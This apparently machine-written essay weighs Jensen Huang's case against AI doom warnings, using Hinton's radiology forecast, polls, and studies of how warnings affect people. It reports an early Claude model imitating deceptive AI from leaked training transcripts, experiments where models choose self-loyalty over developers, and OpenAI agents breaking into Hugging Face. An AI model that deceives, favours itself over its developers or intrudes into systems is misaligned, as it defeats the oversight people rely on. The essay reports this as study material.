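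The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, members of both wrote that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if, within the next few years, companies started using a system that could do nearly everything people can do. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether that will happen.

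## How earlier predictions turned out

Huang thinks the people who raise the alarm about AI are bad at predicting the future, including whether companies will soon run AI that can do nearly everything people can. His main evidence is the failed forecast that AI would replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. But Huang says the technical half of that forecast came true, and some of his own forecasts have failed too.

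### What Hinton said about radiologists

*Is the Singularity Near?* quotes at length a prediction Hinton made in 2016 at a machine learning conference in Toronto. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down, and said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning (the method behind today's neural networks) would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

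The deadline was therefore 2021, or 2026 at the latest. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates the prediction that AI would do the diagnostic work from the advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on things he was no expert on, such as how hospitals work, how many scans patients need and what the law allows.

Later accounts have made Hinton's 2016 prediction broader than it was. Cantrill (2026) writes in *Fool's Expertise* that Hinton predicted radiology would "cease to exist by 2021", and Huang told Becky Quick that a famous computer scientist had expected it to be the first job "wiped out". But Hinton did advise medical schools to stop training radiologists, which implies that he expected far fewer would be needed, so it is fair to judge his prediction on jobs as well.

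### What happened to the profession

The number of American radiologists rose. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) cites an economist's estimate of about 10% growth over ten years. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that the number of radiologists enrolled in Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Huang puts the increase at 20%, according to TechCentral.ie.

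Employers can't find enough radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez counts 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. These figures are better evidence against Hinton's prediction than the headcount is. Training a radiologist takes about nine years after college, so many who qualified recently had chosen medicine before he made it. The headcount could not have fallen quickly even if he had been right, but pay would have fallen much sooner.

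A study described in Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* found that the number of practising radiologists grew by 12% between 2010 and 2022, but the number per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. Gonzalez (2026), in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*, reports that CT and MRI scans have increased substantially since 2016, that radiologists' workloads have reached record levels, and that patients wait much longer for someone to read their scans.

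The Harvard economist David Cutler disagrees. Radiology Business' *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists* reports his view that Americans have needed fewer scans. His data end in 2016, so the newer figures are more relevant here. However, those newer figures come from a research institute that the radiologists' professional body founded, and radiologists benefit if policymakers believe there is a shortage.

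AI tools multiplied over the same period. By the end of March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,164 AI devices for radiology, about three quarters of all the medical AI devices on its list, according to RT Medical. Authorisation allows a company to sell a device, but hospitals may rarely or never use it.

### Whether AI reads scans better

Huang told Quick that AI is now "completely superhuman" at studying scans and that "100 percent of radiology" uses it. He dates the superhuman performance to about 2019 or 2020 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. If he is right, Hinton's technical prediction came true earlier than Hinton expected. Huang told Quick that on this point "the computer scientist is absolutely right".

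Huang is too generous to Hinton. According to Gans, most AI radiology tools detect one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says detection tools can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to check for false detections. Other Stanford researchers found that AI tools can invent a diagnosis for an X-ray they never analysed, according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*.

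AI does very well at some narrower tasks. Boles Blogs summarises a trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women that compared the usual reading of mammograms by two radiologists with reading by one radiologist and an AI system. The AI group needed 44% less reading work and had 12% fewer cancers appear between screenings. American clinics would not save as much work, because they usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram. By Hinton's later deadline, AI could match radiologists at particular tasks or help them do better, but it could not take over the full range of scans that radiologists read.

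### Tasks and purpose

Huang says radiologists still have jobs because a job's tasks and its purpose are "related, not the same". Reading a scan is a task, while the purpose is to diagnose disease and help patients. He told Quick that AI can do his own tasks, typing and talking, yet he works harder than ever. He also argues that faster reading lets a hospital scan and treat more patients, which brings in more income, so the hospital hires more radiologists.

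Huang told Fridman about Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that makes the first step more precise. It describes how little a computer gains when only part of its work speeds up. If a task takes up a share s of the working time and AI makes it k times faster, the whole job takes 1 − s + s/k as long as before. Gans puts diagnosis at about a third of a radiologist's time. Even if AI read every scan instantly, the job would take two thirds as long, so one radiologist could handle 1.5 times as many patients. Hospitals would need as many radiologists as before if the number of patients rose by half, and fewer if it rose by less.

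By the same formula, if AI can do 90% of the work instantly, one person can do the work of ten, and the distinction won't keep everyone employed unless demand grows tenfold. Huang concedes that people whose "job is the task", such as those in call centres, are likely to suffer. One economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are reasonably safe as long as AI doesn't make a "quantum leap" to something like general intelligence, but most people who expect catastrophe think it will.

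The radiology figures support Huang's first step, since AI took over part of the work and the profession did not shrink. They give much less support to his second step, that AI creates the jobs. Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance, which would have raised demand even without AI. If AI had greatly sped up reading scans, patients should also be waiting less for their results, but they are waiting longer.

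Huang also leaves out the legal limits on replacing radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that AI could replace "a great deal" of radiologists if the rules allowed it. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department called this unrealistic and unhelpful. If Katz is even partly right, regulation has protected some of the jobs that Huang attributes to productivity.

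### How Hinton explains the mistake

In May 2025, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. It is hard to accept that he meant only image analysis, because his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only as a claim about the whole job. As for timing, almost any failed forecast can be described as early, and this one was worth testing because it had a deadline.

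He was franker in a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he called it "a bad prediction" and gave two reasons. He said people use much more health care when it gets cheaper, so reading scans faster leads to more scans. He had also misunderstood the job, because his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and spent his days interpreting scans.

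That is close to Cantrill's criticism that Hinton never asked what radiologists do. Hinton's knowledge of the field still seems vague, since he put the number of approved AI systems at around a hundred, less than a tenth of the real figure. He expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but says he doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer. Huang and Hinton now explain the failure in almost the same way, and both think call-centre workers are in trouble.

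### Other predictions by worried people

Huang needs more than one famous mistake to show that a whole group has a horrible record. Huxiu's *黄仁勋在All-In峰会上反驳AI末日论* (2026) adds a second, the forecast that AI would write 90% of code. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that this would happen within three to six months, and across the industry it did not. But Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae covered, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Amodei was wrong about the date, but he was much closer than someone who had dismissed the idea.

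Neither forecast was about a catastrophe. GPT-2 would be a fairer example for Huang. OpenAI at first withheld the language model in 2019 because it feared misuse, then released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of it. An example against him is a pair of 2021 forecasts on whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, put the chance above 16%, while Christiano, who was less pessimistic, put it at 8%. AI reached that level in time.

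These are anecdotes too. A fair comparison would score every forecast each side made, and forecasting tournaments come closest to doing that. In the 2022 tournament, the more worried group was less wrong about AI progress.

### Huang's own record

"Most of my predictions have been right," Huang told Quick, and the audience laughed. He was right about his biggest one, the bet on deep learning. He told Fridman that he reasons about a future until he is convinced "there's no way it won't happen", then spends years persuading his board, employees and partners. This is a good way to run a company, but it also means that he helps bring about what he predicts, so his successes are weaker evidence that he can judge events outside his control.

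Some of Huang's predictions have turned out less well. In January 2025 he said that very useful quantum computers were probably 15 to 30 years away, and the shares of companies that make them fell sharply. Two months later he invited several of their chief executives on stage to explain why he was wrong. In February 2024 he told an audience in Dubai that the usual advice to teach every child programming was almost the opposite of the truth, because nobody would need to program. By 2026 he was telling Fridman that the number of programmers would grow. He can reconcile the two claims by counting as a coder anyone who describes a program to an AI, which he thinks has raised the number of potential coders from 30 million to perhaps a billion. Even so, his 2024 advice had the same weakness as Hinton's, because both men inferred what people should stop learning directly from what a machine could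 do.

Some of Huang's forecasts are impossible to score. In a conversation published by Singju Post, the investor Brad Gerstner recalled Huang saying that inference, the running of trained models, would grow a billion-fold. Huang replied, "I underestimate," but the forecast as Gerstner recalled it had no deadline.

In March 2026, Fridman asked Huang how far away artificial general intelligence (AGI) was, suggesting 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. AGI has many definitions, and Fridman chose an AI system that could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

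Huang's reasons for saying AGI had arrived were much more modest than the claim. He pointed out that Fridman had said a billion dollars but not "forever", so an AI agent might meet the definition by creating a little app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use before it went out of business. He called this "possible" but gave no example of it happening. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Huang had used the easiest reading of the definition, so a reader who sees only a headline that he thinks AGI has arrived learns almost nothing about what he believes AI can do.

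### "God AI" after a year of results

Two months before that, Huang had said that "God AI" would arrive on "biblical scales", or even "galactic scales" in PC Gamer's longer quotation, and that he saw no researchers able to create it. Only the first remark was a forecast, and it gave no date. The second described the situation in January 2026.

Three results from later that year bear on it.

- In September came OpenAI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow, known as the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported, and a computer checked the proof. A mathematician disputes the credit for the method.
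- In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned a standard logic puzzle, in which one looks for a set of yes-or-no choices that satisfies a list of conditions. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of choices. Many other results in computer science had assumed it, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, whose central algorithm a Claude model had found without human help.
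- Also in October, Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day.

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that people also use for writing and programming, so the physics result is evidence of breadth as well as skill. It counts against Huang's view, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, that "all kinds of new models" will be necessary. His example was the computation required by a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer compares every piece of a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the comparisons. This limits how much such a model can take in at once, but it did not prevent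 these systems from doing research mathematics or physics.

These results do not amount to God AI as Huang defined it. His list included genomes, molecules and proteins, while the results are about mathematics, computing and well-defined calculations. In all three cases someone could check the answer without running an experiment. A claim about how a drug affects the liver can take years to test, so progress there may be much slower. The results also don't show that one system did everything, and 10,000 agents working together only loosely count as a single system. A model that calls on a specialised protein program would fit that description even less well.

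Huang's description of January 2026 is therefore still accurate, but "biblical scales" looks like a poor guess after ten months in which AI settled questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. Huang gave no date, so it is hard to say how poor the guess was, whereas people can say exactly how wrong Hinton was because his 2016 prediction included a date.

### Whether a wrong forecast about jobs bears on extinction

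The forecast that radiologists would lose their jobs rested on four assumptions: AI would read scans better than doctors, reading scans was most of the job, demand for scans would stay roughly level, and hospitals would be free to do without radiologists. Hinton was about half right on the first and wrong on the rest. The argument that AI could escape human control shares the first assumption, in the broad sense that AI must become very capable. It doesn't depend on the other three, because a system that broke into computers and copied itself would not be limited by patient demand or Medicare's payment rules.

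Hinton's failed prediction about radiology is a reason to trust his confidence less, because he had called it "completely obvious". Cantrill goes further and argues that Hinton exceeds his expertise on the future of humanity just as he did on radiology. Cantrill has a point, because the outcome depends on governments and companies as well as neural networks. But Huang is no expert on governments either, and whether people can control advanced AI is much closer to Hinton's subject than hospital staffing is.

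The typical figures from the surveys and tournaments are lower than Hinton's but still above zero, so rejecting his estimate doesn't justify putting the risk at zero either.

The record of extinction predictions can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success. Everyone who has named a date for the end of the world has been wrong so far. These failures are a good reason to ignore a new prediction that doesn't explain how extinction would happen, but they are a poor way to judge an argument whose steps people can examine.

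Survival up to now is weak evidence for a similar reason. Gans compares radiologists to the canary that miners took underground to warn them of gas, and argues that a healthy canary should make people less afraid for other jobs. That is fair for jobs like radiology and for AI like today's, but miners who go deeper have to check the air again. Billions of harmless conversations with chatbots provide very little evidence about the safety of systems far more capable than people, which nobody has run yet.

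Huang points out that people work to prevent disasters, which is another reason to be careful when judging past alarms. When no disaster follows a warning, people may have prevented one because of the warning, so it shouldn't automatically count as a failed prediction. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the danger was exaggerated or the repairs worked.

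## Whether warnings of catastrophe do harm

Huang thinks warnings about AI change people's behavior for the worse. He says they frighten investors, make Americans avoid AI and put young people off college, and he has called existential fears a "distraction". Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Huang's unsourced figure of 90% for messaging about doom is hard to check. The sentence TechSpot quotes combines "the end of the world and the pessimism", so it is unclear whether an article about lost jobs or electricity bills would count. Including such articles would produce a far higher figure than counting only those about extinction. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute examined 760 articles on AI in British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about companies' products, initiatives and announcements. That was four years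 before ChatGPT, and coverage has surely become gloomier since. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi cite a later study of British headlines when they write that alarmist coverage "often" takes up existential themes, which is a much weaker claim than Huang's 90%.

### Investment

Windows Central's headline, *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments*, makes Huang's claim about safety investment sound like fact, but on No Priors he put "I think" in front of it.

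Investors show few signs of being scared off, even though the AI labs' own warnings grew louder in 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, about 80% more than in 2025.

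Huang's own account of the market doesn't suggest a lack of willing investors. According to the Milken Institute transcript, he told Becky Quick in May that OpenAI and Anthropic were "just racing for capacity", and that start-ups had received $100 billion the previous year, which he called the largest investment in human history. Spending might still have risen even faster without any warnings.

Warnings may even attract money, since saying that a technology could overpower humanity implies that it will be extremely powerful. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AGI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate it. Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but some safety researchers worry more that warnings speed up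 AI than that they slow it down.

Total spending is a poor guide to safety, because most of it goes to buildings and machines that can be used for any kind of work. The companies don't publish comparable safety budgets. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 alone is more than 5,000 times the initial £100 million that the British government committed in 2023 to the team that became AISI.

Huang could reply that AI becomes safer whenever anyone pays to improve it, whether or not the money is labelled "safety". "Technology that is better is safer," he told Quick, and gave the car as his example. Better models do invent facts less often, but AISI found that more capable models are becoming harder to monitor. Work on monitoring depends much more than work on invented facts does on people who are worried about the problem, including donors who fund unprofitable research. Warnings probably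 increase this kind of spending. Huang himself expects it to grow, and Dina reports his prediction that the computing power used to evaluate models could increase tenfold.

### Whether Americans avoid AI

Huang told Quick his greatest fear is that "science fiction stories" will make AI so unpopular in the United States that people won't use it. He argued that America gained from the last industrial revolution by applying the technology, not by inventing it. He made the same argument to graduates of Carnegie Mellon University in May 2026. NVIDIA's *Your Career Starts at the Beginning of the AI Revolution* (2026) quotes him as saying that societies which retreat from a technology "only surrender the opportunity to shape it and to benefit from it". In July, he told Axios that scaring workers and companies off AI was a greater danger than the catastrophes people predict.

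The historical point is a good one, because a country can invent a machine and still fall behind a neighbour that puts it in more factories. But Americans are using AI more. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, shows that the share of adults who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November. The share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% over the same seven months.

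Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that more Americans were using AI while a growing number thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly a quarter of adults use chatbots every day, yet more people expect AI to affect them badly than well. People often use things they disapprove of, such as social media they struggle to give up. Employers may also leave them little choice about using AI.

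Some other countries use AI more than the United States does. In *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 44% in France and 28% in the United States, which ranked 24th. Microsoft sells AI and based these estimates partly on data from its own products, so the ranking may not be exact. Still, the gap is large and gives Huang's worry some support.

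Fear alone can't explain the gap. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. An Ipsos poll described in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* found that AI products made 63% of American adults nervous. These results partly fit Huang's account, but France is in one of the more nervous regions and is still far ahead of the United States. Schools, employers, government programmes and the age of the population also differ between countries, and a comparison of national averages can't separate their effects.

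### What people are worried about

Even if dislike of AI does slow its use, Huang would have to show that stories about the end of the world cause the dislike. Polls on the pace of AI provide little evidence of this. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, while only 2% said AI was advancing too slowly. In one May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said "too fast". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a September AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

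Between February and September, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher said AI could kill everyone. These polls don't show the clear rise one would expect if such news drove opinion on the pace of AI. But differences in the questions' wording could hide a modest rise. Pew, for example, let people answer "not sure", and 16% did.

Fear of extinction is common. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But "somewhat concerned" is a mild answer, and people have many other worries about AI. Seven in ten respondents to Quinnipiac's March poll thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, and Generation Z was the most pessimistic. Pew found that most people expect AI to put their personal information at risk.

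The two most widely supported government priorities in the AP-NORC poll were keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). About eight in ten adults called each very or extremely important. Support for human control could reflect warnings about losing control of AI, but it could equally come from people who want a person rather than a program to decide on their mortgage. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, the reason Huang and Trump most often give for going faster.

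People worry about what a nearby data centre will do to their bills. Dina reports Huang's complaint that alarmism reduces local support for the industry. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it added $50. Asked for their biggest concern, 29% chose electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. People can object to a higher bill without being influenced by science fiction, and the industry would probably win more local support by paying for its own power lines than by arguing with Geoffrey Hinton.

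None of these polls can show what causes what. Distrust of technology companies may lead people to believe the worst about jobs, privacy and extinction. If so, silencing talk of extinction would not reduce their distrust.

### College and careers

Huang told Ezra Klein that doom rhetoric could scare young people away from college. In Scribner's account, the fear he described was that AI would leave them without a job. He had made a similar argument about software engineering in April. Ma quotes him as saying that it would be "hurtful" to talk graduates out of the profession if America turned out to need more engineers than ever. Both complaints are about employment forecasts. Someone could warn that AI will kill everyone while expecting it to create millions of jobs first, and that warning would not give students the same reason to avoid computer science.

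Total enrolment at American colleges grew by about 1% in autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects their enrolment records, so there is no sign that students are avoiding college in general. But enrolment in computer science fell after years of growth. This is the best evidence for Huang's narrower worry. If demand for engineers keeps rising, as he expects, some of the students who decided against computer science will have made a mistake.

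Students had other reasons to hesitate. According to Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Has a Surprising Message for Graduates*, unemployment among recent graduates reached a four-year high at the start of 2026, and companies including Cloudflare and Snap blamed layoffs on AI. A student who reads that employers are cutting jobs may hesitate without hearing any warning of catastrophe. Huang's own advice has also been inconsistent. In 2024 he told an audience in Dubai that nobody would need to program. Burleigh (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says people need to find success*, reports that by December 2025 he was recommending factory work and saying that successful people don't all need a PhD. A teenager could understandably take that as an argument against college, although it isn't one.

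A few students have left university because they feared the existential risk from AI. Forbes reported in 2025 on Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, came to doubt that she would live to graduate, and left to work at the Center for AI Safety. She may have made a sensible career choice if the danger is substantial, but she gave up a valuable education for nothing if it is negligible. Whether the warning harmed her therefore depends on whether it is true, a question Huang hoped to avoid by talking about the effects of warnings.

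### The distraction experiments

Others argued before Huang that talk of existential risk distracts from present problems, and the argument usually comes from people who want stricter regulation of AI companies. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors were concerned about harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Huang also wants governments to look at actual harm, but without slowing the industry down.

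Hoes and Gilardi tested the charge in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples by sex and political ideology.

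Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening passages, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups. Everyone then rated whether AI was capable of causing various existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

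The warnings slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, it was 0.31 points, which could easily have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run.

If existential warnings distract people, concern about immediate harms should fall among those who read them. In the first study, it rose by 0.18 points on the capability scale. The third study found smaller increases that could have been due to chance. Only the second study found any evidence of distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third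 study, the impact rating rose by 0.11 points. A calculation from the published figures suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with that result.

In every group, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The paper's title claims more than this. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas Huang and the editors of *Nature* are complaining about years of coverage. Participants also answered questions about AI policy and a petition for responsible development, but the article concentrates on distraction. The experiments did not measure whether frightened people stop using AI, and Huang has cited no experiment that shows they do.

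Warnings of catastrophe may affect governments differently, because ministers have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what existential warnings do to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. At least one case supports the critics. Before Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit's focus on the most advanced systems had squeezed out the people AI was already affecting.

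Swoboda and colleagues looked for a wider pattern of warnings distracting governments and did not find one. They reason that warnings distract governments only if they shift political attention towards the future at the expense of present harms. They found that attention to present harms had held steady, and in some areas had grown, while talk of existential risk increased. Attention to AI as a whole had grown, so each camp could get more of it. That may not last if the subject stops being new.

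### Models that learn from stories about AI

Science fiction could also do harm more directly, by shaping how AI behaves. Language models learn from text that includes novels about murderous computers and essays explaining why AI would seek power. A model that has learned how people expect an AI to behave might then behave that way. In "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei suggests that stories of AI rebellion could shape a model's expectations about itself and so help to cause a rebellion.

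Amodei's company, Anthropic, had already seen something similar. Its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 said that an early version of the model sometimes acted like the deceptive AI in a set of fictional scenarios, transcripts of which had accidentally entered the training data. The text that misled the model came from Anthropic's own safety research, which was trying to prevent deception, rather than from novelists.

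In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Only the training text about AI differed. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile characters such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added millions of artificial documents to the ordinary web text, making up about 1% of the total. These included mock news stories, research papers and science fiction, and showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other.

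The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions. In one, the assistant was designing its successor and could make the new system loyal either to its developers or to the assistant itself. About two thirds of the scenarios came from articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents covered the same situations. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching artificial documents.

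| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, scenarios from articles | Bad choices, scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The gap between the first two rows supports the worry, since ordinary human writing about AI seems to have made the model choose worse. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, from films to technical papers, so the experiment can't show that fiction was the cause. The third row is weaker evidence than it may look. A model that picked at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time, so the extra documents moved the model from a slight preference for good behaviour to no preference. They had no effect on the textbook scenarios.

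Companies train models further to be helpful and safe before selling them. When Tice and colleagues did this further training, the model that had been trained on extra stories about bad AI made *fewer* bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been exposed to more of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training, some of the damage lasted. The benefit of good examples was more dependable. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made the bad choice 9% of the time after the further training, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

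These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers trained each version only once. Frontier labs also use much more elaborate safety training, which might or might not remove the effect. If the results carry over to larger models, they offer little reason to stop writing about dangerous AI. Adding good examples worked far better than deleting bad ones, and many of the good examples had to mention harm because they described an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it.

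### What warnings have achieved

According to Scribner, Huang told Klein that sounding the alarm doesn't mean a person is "doing a social good". He had been more generous two months earlier. The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026) reports his view that the warnings had served their purpose and that it was time for a different conversation. This presumably implies that the warnings had been of some help.

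Britain's AISI is the clearest example. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute in October 2023, in a speech that quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction but told people not to lose sleep over the risk. The government had set aside the first £100 million in April, a month before the statement came out, so the statement can't have prompted that funding. It did help Sunak explain what the institute was for. Much of the public evidence on whether guardrails and monitoring work now comes from AISI's tests, including the evidence that guardrails have improved, which supports Huang's confidence in engineering.

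Warnings have also influenced law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that escapes its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The legislature probably would not have written that clause if nobody had been talking about loss of control. We don't yet know whether the law will prevent any harm, and Huang would count a badly drafted law among the harms that warnings cause.

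If fear of AI cost the United States 0.1% of a year's output, the loss would be about $30 billion. With a catastrophe again valued at $100 trillion, the warnings would offset that loss by lowering the probability of catastrophe by about 0.03 percentage points. That is a small reduction if the risk is anywhere near the 5% that the typical AI researcher gives, but an impossible one if the risk is below 0.03% to begin with. Nobody has measured how much the warnings have lowered the risk, and if Altman was right about Yudkowsky's part in the founding of OpenAI, some of them may have raised it.

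## Who gains from each account of the risk

Huang usually explains warnings about AI by saying that the people who give them stand to gain. He accuses AI companies of seeking rules that favour them, customers for security products, and exemptions from laws that everyone else has to obey. There is some evidence for each accusation. But Nvidia also gains when people believe Huang, so his statements need the same scrutiny.

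### What Huang accuses the labs of

Huang said in a July 2026 interview, reported in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, that some companies hoped the government would help by "creating regulations to their advantage". This is regulatory capture, and the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Much of this effect comes from fixed costs. If a safety report costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on the report, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends 50%.

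The labs' record is mixed. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models, which could have protected OpenAI from newcomers, though he also asked senators to spare smaller companies. In September 2026 Anthropic called for labs to set joint safety standards. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected. Standards written by the biggest companies could easily raise their rivals' costs. But Anthropic also backed California's 2025 law on frontier AI, whose heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that wanted to "suffocate startups", as Huang put it in January, would be unlikely to support such a law.

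At a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September 2026, Huang attributed the attention to cybersecurity to companies with new products on the way. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Eighteen days later, Nvidia launched its own platform for stopping rogue agents. Hong points out that more protection against such agents would also increase demand for chips. Huang may have been half joking about a market he was about to enter. The security industry had no need to invent the problem, though, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

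董 reports that Huang told Klein he had never before heard a chief executive ask for waivers of antitrust and product-liability law to control the company's own pace. A sincere company could have a reason to ask for the antitrust waiver. The law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a pact among labs to train more slowly might count as one. A lab that wanted everyone to slow down for safety would need the same exemption as a cartel.

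A liability waiver is harder to defend on safety grounds, because liability makes carelessness expensive. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to shield frontier developers from liability for some mass-casualty harms, provided that they published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, so on liability Huang's accusation fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic, the company most people assume he means.

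### The quarrel with Amodei

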